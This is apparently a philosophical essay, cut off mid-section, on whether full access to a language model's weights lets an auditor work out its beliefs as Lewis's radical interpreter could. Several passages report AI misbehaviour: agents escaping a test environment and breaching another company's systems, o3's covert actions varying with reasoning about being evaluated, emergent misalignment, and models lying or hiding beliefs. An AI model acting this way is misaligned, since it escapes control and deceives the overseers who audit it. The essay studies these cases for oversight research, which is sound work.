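# Does full access to a neural network's weights make us Lewis's all-knowing interpreter?

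## Lewis's interpreter and the argument from full access

Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them under the right principles. Its main rival, representationalism, holds that a believer must carry an inner representation of what it believes, perhaps something like a sentence stored in the head. Interpretationists focus instead on patterns in what a creature does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with Heddy, who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. If we ascribe to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming, these actions fall into a simple pattern that a purely physical description of her body would miss. Daniel Dennett, who with Donald Davidson is the best-known defender of the view, holds that Heddy's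 having the belief consists only in her fitting such a pattern. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs too.

Interpretationism places few requirements on what a believer is made of, so it extends easily to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Under the interpretationist test given in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The test does not mention consciousness or sentience.

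Philosophers disagree about how much evidence an interpreter may use. The American philosopher David Lewis allowed the most.

### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter getting to know a man, Karl. The interpreter starts with the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, which Lewis labelled P, but knows nothing of Karl's beliefs, desires or language. The task is to "solve for the rest" from P.

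The rest has three parts. Ao is the set of Karl's attitudes (his beliefs and desires) as we would express them in our language. Ak is the same set as Karl would express it in his. M specifies what Karl's sentences mean, chiefly the conditions under which each sentence is true, together with a grammar that builds those conditions up from smaller parts. Lewis's example of a sentence Karl might use is "ownsnay isyay itewhay". An interpreter could discover that Karl believes whatever this sentence expresses and still not know that Karl believes snow is white, which is why Ao and Ak are listed separately.

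Each entry in Ao or Ak has the form "Karl believes (or desires), to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context." A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability.

P is enormous. Lewis's inventory runs as follows:

- how Karl moves, what forces he exerts on his surroundings, and what light, sound or chemical substances he absorbs or emits;
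- the same facts about all of his material parts, "great or small, permanent or temporary";
- the masses and charges of his particles, and the magnitude and direction of all the fields, potentials and radiation that pervade him;
- his physical history as well as his present state;
- the lawlike, counterfactual and causal dependences among these facts, so that P covers what Karl would have done had things gone differently;
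- higher-order facts where the interpreter needs them, for instance that Karl has some states or other that stand in such-and-such a pattern of causes and effects;
- the physics of any psionic fields or astral bodies, should Karl turn out to interact with such things.

Lewis jokingly includes astral bodies because he wanted P to cover everything that interacts with Karl's body. The entries on history and on dependences matter more. A perfect scan of Karl's brain at a single moment would capture only a small part of P, because it would leave out how he came to be in that state. Other statements of the problem are broader. Edward Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* lets the interpreter have Karl's environment, evolutionary ancestry and potential futures, and Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, moved the target from Karl alone to Karl's kind. Davidson's interpreter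 starts from far less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes that evidence as observable behaviour, in particular which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances.

### Six principles and three methods

P describes masses and movements but not beliefs, so the interpreter needs rules about which attitudes may go with which physical facts. Lewis took these constraining principles from common sense. He thought ordinary people share a general theory of persons that amounts to "a mass of platitudes" about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to the senses and to action. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to that theory. Lewis deliberately kept scientific discoveries out of the theory because he thought that psychologists who added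 a principle that went beyond common sense would be changing the subject from belief to something else.

He proposed six principles, and warned that some might be redundant and that he might have overlooked others.

1. Charity. The interpreter should take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, by our lights, while allowing for his circumstances. In the improved version, some common method of learning from evidence must lead approximately to our beliefs from our life histories and approximately to Karl's beliefs from his; some common set of basic values must do the same for desires.
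2. Rationalization. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. "What he does" here means raw bodily movement: fingers tracing a path, not a man signing a cheque.
3. Truthfulness. Karl's attitudes about speech should make him a party to a convention of truthfulness in his language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, should believe that his partners in conversation want the same, and should come to believe in a lion when he hears it.
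4. Generativity. The interpreter must be able to specify the meanings of Karl's sentences by finite rules, preferably fairly simple and uniform ones.
5. Manifestation. Karl's beliefs, as he would put them himself, should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
6. Triangle. Karl's attitudes should come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

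Lewis hoped to spell out Rationalization with decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. In the version of the theory that Richard Jeffrey developed, and to which Lewis refers, the expected utility of an option $b$ is

$$EU(b) = \sum_w Cr(w \mid b)\, u(w),$$

where $w$ ranges over the ways things might turn out, $Cr(w \mid b)$ is Karl's credence in $w$ on the supposition that he does $b$, and $u(w)$ is how much he desires $w$. Rationalization then demands that the movement recorded in P score at least as high as each alternative movement open to Karl.

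Rationalization alone is not enough to choose between interpretations. Suppose Karl's arm goes up as a bus approaches. On one interpretation, he wants the bus to stop, and his credence that it will stop is 0.9 if he raises his arm and 0.2 if he keeps it down. If a stop scores 1 and anything else scores 0, raising his arm has an expected score of 0.9, against 0.2 for keeping it down. On a perverse interpretation, Karl wants the bus to drive past, and his credence that it will do so is 0.9 if he raises his arm and 0.2 if he keeps it down. The arithmetic is identical, so Rationalization cannot separate the two interpretations. Charity can, because P includes Karl's history with buses, and nobody who learned from that history in a remotely familiar way would conclude that waving makes drivers speed past.

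Lewis compared three methods for combining all six principles. Method 1 borrows from Davidson. The interpreter uses Charity to make a first guess at Karl's beliefs, then uses Manifestation and Karl's dispositions to speak to find out which of his own sentences he believes. The interpreter next adjusts beliefs and meanings together, which must satisfy Triangle and balance Charity against Generativity, and then works out Karl's desires by Rationalization. If the revised attitudes would have changed the reading of Karl's speech, the interpreter repeats the process until the answer is stable. Lewis doubted that this method was adequate, because it makes no use of Truthfulness and lets Karl's behaviour in general constrain his desires but not his beliefs.

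In Method 2, which Lewis leaned towards, the interpreter starts with Ao, filling in all of Karl's attitudes from his behaviour and his life history of evidence. This step uses only Rationalization and Charity, and treats Karl's speech as just more behaviour. The interpreter then works out meanings using Truthfulness and Generativity. Ak follows from Triangle, and Manifestation should be satisfied automatically.

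Method 3 is what Lewis called "the obvious holistic non-method". The interpreter fills in Ao, Ak and M together, balancing the six principles as well as possible. If nobody could break the problem into steps without losing determinacy, this would be the only method left. That did not trouble Lewis, who wrote that his imaginary knower "will not mind trying all possible complete solutions". Lewis's account does not require a quick way of finding the right interpretation, or any practical way at all.

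The account also does not guarantee exactly one right interpretation. Lewis granted two sources of indeterminacy. First, the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts. In W. V. Quine's example, a word that a speaker uses whenever a rabbit appears might apply to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Second, sometimes no solution fits every principle perfectly, and several different compromises are equally good. Lewis suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refused to accept that two perfect solutions could disagree about Karl's beliefs. He said that a proof that the known constraints permitted such a pair would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He presented this as an article of faith, introducing it with the word "credo", and gave little argument for it.

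### The mighty knower

Lewis was asking by what constraints, and to what extent, the physical truth about Karl (P) settles the truth about what Karl believes, desires and means. He put the question as "how do the facts determine these facts?" and explicitly ruled out reading his account as advice to interpreters. His problem, he wrote, "is not any real-life task of finding out" about Karl's mind. The "mighty knower" who advances from omniscience about P to omniscience about everything P determines only dramatizes the question, and the device is safe as long as we can take it or leave it.

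Lewis explicitly distinguished his knower from a real investigator, who does not have all of P and may also be short of endurance, intelligence or memory, but who does not aspire to know everything about Karl's mind. He rightly called the extra obstacles irrelevant to his topic. He presupposed that two Karls exactly alike with respect to P could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings, a doctrine he called "a sort of minimal materialism". That doctrine says that P determines these facts about Karl, which does not guarantee that someone who knows P can work them out. Similarly, the digits of a two-thousand-digit number determine its prime factors, but a person can know every digit and have no idea what the factors are.

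The passage has made it hard to classify Lewis. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, defines a strict version of the view on which it is knowable a priori that someone believes a thing if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, an idealized human being, would be disposed to say so. The interpreter's judgement is indispensable to that account. Byrne quotes the "real-life task" passage and concludes that Lewis is "certainly not an interpretivist". Elliott agrees that the label misleads and blames the 1974 paper for much of the confusion. On Elliott's reading, Lewis was an analytic functionalist, for whom beliefs and desires are whatever states play roughly the roles that common-sense psychology gives them. (Lewis's later papers sort the principles that describe those roles into principles of fit and principles of humanity.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, lists the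 1974 paper alongside Dennett and Davidson as a source for interpretationism. Much of this dispute is about what the word means. Lewis is an interpretationist if it means only that the correct beliefs to ascribe are the ones the right principles pick out, but not if it means that some interpreter's verdict has to figure in the account of what belief is, since his account would lose nothing if the knower were removed.

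For decades it made little difference whether anyone took the knower literally, because nobody could collect P for a human being. Artificial neural networks make the literal reading tempting. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) adapts Lewis's problem to them. The task is to solve for an AI system's attitudes, given the computational facts about it (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and the relevant facts about its environment. The ideal product would be a thought log, a running list of what the system believes and wants, and Chalmers notes that its entries could take Lewis's form of ascription. Chalmers writes that interpreting Karl is not a real-life task, largely because we lack the necessary knowledge of Karl's brain states and behaviour. We can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI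 system, so interpreting one is "more of a real-life task".

This credits Lewis with a reason he did not give. Lewis listed missing parts of P among the real investigator's troubles, along with limited endurance, intelligence and memory, but he set them all aside because he was not asking how to find anything out. Supplying P removes only the first of these obstacles. Chalmers's own aim of finding out what a particular AI system believes is still sensible, and he calls the programme highly nontrivial, but Lewis's argument does not show how to achieve it.

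### What full access gives

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and determine how the network turns any input into an output. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

A language model is usually a transformer, which reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the model's fixed vocabulary has its own integer. A forward pass is the computation that predicts the next token from a given text, such as "Snow is".

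First a small program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, perhaps "Snow" and "is", and looks up their integers. The network replaces each integer with a vector, a list of numbers that it reads from a table among its weights. The vectors then travel through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings information from earlier positions into the vector at a given position, so that the vector at "is" can come to reflect that the subject is snow. Each layer also has a feed-forward component (an MLP, for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Both components add their result to the vector that is already there. In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

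$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ can draw on that position and the ones before it, never on later ones. After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

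$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The token "white" might get a high probability here and "angry" a very low one. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces a chatbot's answer one token at a time.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Counting only the vector that leaves each layer, Gaperon produces 131,072 activations per token, or about 131 million for a passage of a thousand tokens, which an ordinary computer can store.

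Full access to a network means having its weights and being able to run it, record every activation, and change any weight or activation. With enough computing power, someone with this access can rerun the network on the same input a thousand times in a morning, altering one neuron each time and recording everything that happens inside it. No neuroscientist has anything like this access to a brain, and nobody can rerun Karl's Tuesday morning with one neuron changed.

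### The argument

It seems, then, that an auditor, meaning a person, team or AI system trying to find out what a network believes or aims at, might be in the position of Lewis's knower. The network's outputs correspond to Karl's movements, and its weights and activations correspond to his particles and fields. Lewis also included in P facts about what would have happened if something had been different. The auditor can find the corresponding facts about a network by changing a weight or activation and running the network again. With its assumptions stated, the argument goes like this.

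1. Lewis's interpreter can work out the subject's beliefs from P and the constraining principles.
2. Full access supplies P for a network, or all of P that matters.
3. Whoever has those facts also knows what follows from them.
4. We have the constraining principles.
5. The working-out is feasible for us.

Therefore, whoever has full access to a network can work out what it believes.

Chalmers makes a weaker claim. He says that we ought to be able to determine a system's attitudes if we had complete knowledge of its algorithmic state and a complete psychosemantic theory, meaning a theory of the conditions under which a physical or computational state is a belief or desire with a given content. He adds that we have nothing close to such a theory, and that we cannot know every algorithmic fact about a system, because no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt.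 He therefore does not yet accept premise 4 of the numbered argument, and he qualifies premise 3.

Premise 1 is close to true by stipulation. Lewis's interpreter has all of P, knows the principles and has no limits of time, memory or intelligence, so the interpreter can find whatever P and the principles settle. Where the principles leave Karl's beliefs indeterminate, the interpreter can report only that they are indeterminate. The right answer may also be that the subject has no beliefs at all. Lewis allowed for that even with Karl, and it is a real possibility with a network, so "what it believes" in the conclusion has to allow for the answer "nothing".

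Premises 3 and 5 fail in different ways, though they can look like the same assumption. Lewis put counterfactual and higher-order facts directly into P, so his interpreter never has to derive them. Such facts follow from a network's weights, but an auditor can have the weights without knowing the facts. Premise 3 does not account for this difference. According to premise 5, someone must derive the facts and then search for the interpretation that best fits the principles, and an auditor could do both. Every actual auditor is a bounded interpreter, with limited time, memory and computing power, so premise 5 has to hold for bounded interpreters, and Lewis's unlimited knower is no evidence that it does.

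"What the weights contain and what they leave out" tests premise 2, where the obvious worry is that the weights leave out the history Lewis included in P. "Having every fact and knowing what follows from it" covers premise 3, "The principles that lead from physical facts to beliefs" covers premise 4, and "The computational cost of working out an interpretation" covers premise 5. People can also check consequences of the conclusion directly by comparing auditors who can see inside a network with auditors who cannot, and "What looking inside has added in practice" covers those comparisons. If premise 3 or premise 5 fails, Lewis would say that the network's beliefs, if it has any, stay the same and only our knowledge of them suffers. Some philosophers tie belief more closely to what an interpreter could actually do, and "Whether an interpreter's limits bear on what a system believes" discusses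 that disagreement.

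## What the weights contain and what they leave out

Premise 2 is that full access supplies P for a network, or all of P that matters. Read strictly, this is false, because Karl's P consists of masses, charges, forces and fields, and a file of weights lists none of these. The file does not even specify which chips will run the network. The premise can be true only if some other body of facts can take the place of the physical facts in Lewis's account.

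### Computation in place of physics

Chalmers proposes a replacement in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes as a rough draft. He distinguishes the older projects by what the interpreter starts from. The interpreters of Quine, Davidson and Dennett start from behaviour alone, while Lewis's starts from the physical facts, including those about what goes on inside Karl. Work on AI has in effect introduced a third project, computational interpretation, which starts from the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its environment.

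Two claims support the project. The first is that algorithmic facts are the right ones to start from. A theory of what human mental states represent will cite physical conditions, such as brain processes and connections to the environment, and Chalmers thinks the corresponding conditions for an AI system may be algorithmic. The second is that we can know nearly all of these facts, since we can know exactly what a network is doing and what it would do under various other conditions. With people, we have only behaviour and a few known correlations between brain states and attitudes. Chalmers calls near-full knowledge a head start, but expects the research to take decades.

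He also suggests that a network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. Karl's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because he has it even while he is asleep, whereas an occurrent belief is active at the moment. A weights file on a disk could therefore contain dispositional beliefs, but an auditor who wants to know what the network is judging now has to run it.

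By Lewis's standards, we probably lose little by leaving out the chips. To apply his principles, an interpreter needs to know Karl's movements, his evidence and the causal roles of his inner states. The charge of a particular particle matters only through its effect on these. A network's nearest equivalent to a bodily movement is the token it produces, which an auditor can record exactly. Lewis did not think that belief requires living tissue or some special electrical property, though anyone who does will reject the substitution.

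Hardware does affect the computation in one way. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, and a tiny discrepancy can tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, after which the two texts diverge. For an exact replay, an auditor has to fix both the order of the arithmetic and the random numbers used to pick tokens. The auditor can record everything needed to do this.

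### Recording, replaying and intervening

Lewis wanted the facts about Karl's present state and his material parts, both permanent and temporary. For a network, these parts are roughly the weights and the activations, and full access gives us better information about them than any brain scanner could give us about Karl.

During a conversation, a transformer also stores earlier results in what is called the KV cache. As each token passes through an attention component, the network computes a key vector, which works like an index entry, and a value vector, which holds the information itself. The network then computes a query vector for each later token, and the better the query matches a stored key, the more of the corresponding value it adds to its current calculation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that at token 101, the language model Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000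 links (8 heads, or parallel attention units, × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million.

An auditor can save the whole cache and resume the conversation from the same point a hundred times, asking a different question each time. A psychologist can't do this with Karl, because each question changes him before the next one is asked.

Full access also lets us learn the counterfactual and causal facts in P, one experiment at a time. Chalmers describes one method for doing this, called causal tracing. Researchers gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris", and saved the activations. They ran it again, corrupting only the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and it no longer output "Paris". Then they repeated the same corrupted run, restoring saved activations in only one place at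 a time, to find out which ones would bring back "Paris". Activations in a certain middle layer had the most effect, apart from those just before the output, which naturally matter.

Interventions can also distinguish information that a network uses from information that it merely contains. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite an experiment on subject–verb agreement, the rule that we write "the keys are", not "the keys is". A classifier may be able to tell from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. When researchers erased the information, the model became worse at agreement, which is strong evidence that the model uses it.

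Rationalization and Charity call mainly for facts about what Karl would do if he saw, heard or wanted something different. Experiments like these don't quite provide such facts, because an auditor can force an activation to a value that no input would ever produce. The network's response is still a fact about the network, but it may reveal little about what the network believes.

Lewis's inventory also includes higher-order facts, for example that Karl has some state or other that is caused by a certain kind of evidence and causes a certain kind of action. Full access provides only the material to derive such facts from, and someone still has to find the state. "Having every fact and knowing what follows from it" considers how far an auditor can get, given the number of possible prompts and limits such as the halting problem.

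### The missing life history

P also covers Karl's past. Full access, as defined, includes nothing about the network's past, so an auditor can have it without knowing how the weights came about.

Lewis needed Karl's "life history of evidence and training" because the Principle of Charity makes allowances for it. The evidence is what Karl has had to base his beliefs on. Training can also affect how he learns from evidence and what his basic desires are. It may have made him wary of generalizing too quickly, or given him a taste for raw eel.

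In machine learning, "training" covers something like both Karl's evidence and his upbringing. As Millière and Buckner explain, developers first train a network to predict the next token in text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train the model on selected examples of prompts and good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. Pretraining is a little like Karl's evidence and posttraining like his upbringing, but the comparison is loose because both adjust the same weights.

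Nobody can recover all of the training text from the weights. Five trillion words at about six bytes each come to 30 terabytes. A network with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 0.14 terabytes, less than a two-hundredth as much. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorize some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is bounded. An auditor may therefore be able to extract fragments of the text.

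What the weights leave out can change an interpretation. Suppose a network names the wrong person as a country's prime minister. If its training text ended before the last election, anyone with the same evidence would have made the same mistake, so under Charity the auditor can ascribe an honest false belief. If the text covered the election at length, the auditor has to take other readings more seriously, including that the network has the right belief and is hiding it. The auditor can estimate when the training text ended by asking about other events, but will find it much harder to tell how many reports of the election the text contained.

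History matters even more in teleological theories of content, which Chalmers includes in his survey. According to these theories, what an inner state represents depends on what it correlated with in the environment where the creature evolved or learned, so two networks with identical weights but different pasts could represent different things.

A developer who has kept the training data is much better off, and has a fuller record of the network's past than any biographer has of a person's. The developer can also test the effects of a different past, at least on a small scale, by training new models on selected text, which nobody could do with Karl because he can't be raised a second time. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb. The models still applied agreement correctly when many words came between the two.

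Chalmers counts history among the computational facts, so the near-full knowledge he describes requires the training records as well as the weights. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands. It has to include those records to cover Karl's past.

### What outside auditors are given

Most outside auditors of leading models do not have the weights either. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but people can reach a closed model only through a controlled interface such as a chat product, according to RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank. With *black-box* access, an auditor sees only which outputs follow which inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which adds limited internal information; white-box access, which opens the full system; and outside-the-box access, which provides contextual information.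 A network's history is contextual information, so even complete white-box access need not include it.

Outside investigators can have little access even after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions that the parties had agreed on, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

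Companies have reasons to limit access to a model's internals, which can expose trade secrets and personal information. Outsiders have extracted training data even through ordinary interfaces. Those who evaluate models before release still want more access than they get. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the present arrangement as voluntary and calls for access to activations, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train and steer the model. According to Apollo Research, the European Union's Code of Practice already counts activations as part of adequate access, where appropriate, for a company's in-house evaluators. The group wants outside evaluators to have the same access unless the company can show that they do not need it.

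In one of its experiments, which depended on such access, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages in which the model reasoned about whether it was being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results are facts about what o3 would have done if its reasoning had been different, which is the kind of fact Lewis included in P. A user who cannot edit the reasoning cannot get them. As for the missing history, Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that third-party assessments of training runs should become standard.

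How much the restrictions matter depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors, varying the auditor's size, how deeply it could see into a model and how many queries it could make. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. To detect lies told by four large language models, the auditors needed access to a hidden layer, but additional layers helped little, and more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. All three tasks are easier to set up than finding out what a network believes, because the researchers had correct answers on which to train their auditors, and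 nobody has such answers for a network's beliefs in general.

### The world outside the network

Even a developer with every record might lack something if a system's beliefs depend on its surroundings. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its seas is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. The word "water" refers to H₂O when someone on Earth says it and to XYZ when that person's double on Twin Earth does. Their beliefs seem to differ in the same way, even if everything in their heads matches. Externalism is the view that content depends on the environment in this way.

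Suppose companies on the two planets train networks on texts that match letter for letter. The networks could end up with identical weights. If externalism is right and the networks have beliefs at all, one has beliefs about water and the other about XYZ, and nobody could tell which is which by studying the weights.

The same thing can happen without a second planet. Suppose an AI agent's operators connect it to a practice database on Monday and to the real one on Tuesday, and both are named "orders". The agent's activations could be identical on both days, even though only on Tuesday is it about to delete real orders.

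Chalmers offers three replies. The interpreter could take environmental facts as an extra input, although it is not obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. It could instead settle for narrow content, the part of an attitude's content that depends only on the system's internal states. Or it could mix the two approaches, using environmental facts where they are available and descriptions where they are not, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks we would usually lose little explanatory power by doing so.

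Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, preferred narrow content for Karl too. In a postscript to the 1974 paper, he wrote that the beliefs in Ao are the ones "in the head" that govern behaviour. His example is Pierre, who has heard of a city under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. These are psychological facts about Pierre, but the fact that the city is London is not. If Pierre had the same psychology in a different situation, the city might have been Bristol, and Lewis held that the interpretation should still assign him exactly the same beliefs.

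If we follow Lewis here, the environment is not a serious gap in premise 2. An auditor who finds that the agent intends to delete "the database called orders that I am connected to" can look up which database that is. Externalists will say that this describes only part of the agent's attitude, but they need not conclude that the network has no real beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including causal and informational ones. But an auditor has to look beyond the weights to establish what a network's states are causally connected to.

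### The defective calculator

For Lewis, even narrow beliefs depend partly on facts outside the believer. He wrote in 1983 that interpreting Karl on his own would be right only if Karl were a unique being, because what an inner state is depends partly on what such states do in others of Karl's kind.

Lewis's less controversial comparison is with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a working 58C, a certain hardware state S is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. S counts as that state because of its causal role. For example, when the user recalls register 17, S makes the number appear on the display. Suppose one 58C is made with a fault, so that S makes its display show something else. Someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to connect S with 6099241494. Lewis maintained that the faulty machine still has that number in register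 17 when it is in state S, because S is the state of having that number there in 58Cs generally.

To apply this to people, Lewis replaced the interpretation of one man with a scheme, a rule that takes a person's total physical state at a moment and gives their attitudes and meanings. The best scheme is the one that best fits the constraining principles overall, across the members of the kind, the times of their lives and some of the ways they might have been. Karl has whatever attitudes this scheme assigns to his state. He might therefore believe he is a fool and want fame, even though the best interpretation of him alone would include neither attitude. Such cases have to be exceptional, because the scheme is best only because of how well it fits the ordinary members of the kind.

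If a network's kind consists of its exact copies, Lewis's correction changes little. Copies of a weights file have the same possible states with the same roles, so an auditor who has one has the relevant facts about all of them. In a footnote, Lewis allowed for similarly narrow kinds among people. Human hardware might vary so much, he wrote, that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of his might-have-been counterparts.

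The choice matters more if the kind includes fine-tuned relatives, which are models made by training the same original further. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to adopt a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. Suppose that an activation pattern is a desire to help the user in the original model, but regularly leads to harmful advice in the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model's kind includes only its own copies, the pattern is probably not a desire to help. If the kind also includes the original and thousands of well-behaved relatives, the fine-tuned model is like the faulty calculator, and the pattern is still a desire to help, though it now produces harm. The auditor will want to stop the harmful advice either way, but what the model wants depends on which kind we choose.

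A kind that includes every network with the same architecture is too broad to be very useful. Two networks that start from different random weights generally end up using the same neuron for unrelated purposes, so an interpreter could not read both with one simple scheme. One could instead group systems by function. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an account on which an AI system's identity, within a kind of artifact, depends on how far people can trust it in various contexts and not on its physical make-up. That account might suit a customer who wants to know whether an update has produced a different product, but an interpreter could not use it to decide which activations to compare.

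Lewis did not think there was always a fact about which kind counts. Where different choices of kind lead to conflicting schemes, he said, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. We may then ascribe to Karl only the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, more boldly, every attitude that any of them assigns. An auditor who takes the cautious option and considers related fine-tuned models eligible also needs their weights, which usually only the developer has if the models are closed.

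### Which system is Karl?

Lewis could take for granted which physical system he was talking about. With a language model, there are several candidates, and P contains different facts for each. *This Is So Claude!* lists six framings of an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and a system situated in its surrounding software.

If the subject is the model, meaning the abstract function that the architecture and weights define, a weights file provides nearly all of its internal facts. Chalmers rejects this candidate for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin set out: a model is an abstract object that need not exist in the world, it does not change over the course of a conversation, and its behaviour when computers run it varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits. Interpretationists should take the last objection most seriously. Simon Goldstein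 and Harvey Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely, and they agree that models do not qualify. On their approach, an interpreter cannot settle which entity is Karl before starting to interpret, because the subject is whichever entity can be interpreted successfully.

The hardware running the model is concrete, but if each piece of it were a believer, one conversation could involve several believers, and each of them could be taking part in many unrelated conversations. This is because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many people's conversations at once.

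This leads many philosophers to identify the subject with the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. But companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, which would make two virtual instances and perhaps two minds. Chalmers avoids that result by identifying the subject with the thread, a sequence of virtual instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the things we talk to as quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, that are bound to such threads.

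Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the way a mind would. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to the next, and that this is too little to link them psychologically. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward far richer information than a transcript could preserve. They are right about what the network stores and uses, but the weights and the transcript together determine the contents of the KV cache, apart from rounding. The cache therefore adds causal connections, but no information that someone with both the weights and the transcript couldn't recover. It remains an open question whether such causal connections are enough for a persisting mind. Either way, an auditor with the weights and the full transcript can reconstruct a virtual instance at any point in the conversation.

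Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that personas, the characters a model adopts, determine where one mind ends and another begins. A subject might be the stretch of a conversation during which one persona is active, or the same persona across all the conversations in which it appears. An auditor would need records of conversations with many users to obtain P for the second kind of subject.

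The products people use contain more than a model. RUSI distinguishes a model from a system, which combines the model with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that an assistant's apparent autobiography may come from retrieved conversation logs and stored user profiles. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she is allergic to nuts, and a program saves this in a database. In June the program inserts the note into a new conversation, and the assistant leaves the almonds out of a recipe. The weights never contained the fact, and no activation carried it in April, when she was not using the assistant. Whether the assistant believed in April that she was allergic depends on whether the database is part of the subject being interpreted. To interpret the June conversation, an auditor needs four things that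 are not in the weights file: the database, the instructions the company gave the model, the transcript and a record of which model produced each reply.

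## Having every fact and knowing what follows from it

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and an auditor wants to know whether the model would approve a refund for someone who has lost the receipt but claims to be a nurse. The auditor has the weights and the shop's instructions to the model, which determine the answer apart from rounding and the random choice of tokens. She can run the network on the request and read the reply, but until then she doesn't know what it will be. Premise 3, that whoever has the facts also knows what follows from them, is therefore false even in a simple case. Whether that matters depends on how many such answers an auditor needs and how quickly she can get them.

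### Stored, computable and known

If the shop keeps a log of old conversations and this exact request is in it, the auditor has the answer on her disk, even if she never opens the log. A computer can use the weights file to produce the reply on request, but the file does not contain the reply the way the log does. The auditor knows the answer only once she can use it, for example to warn the shop.

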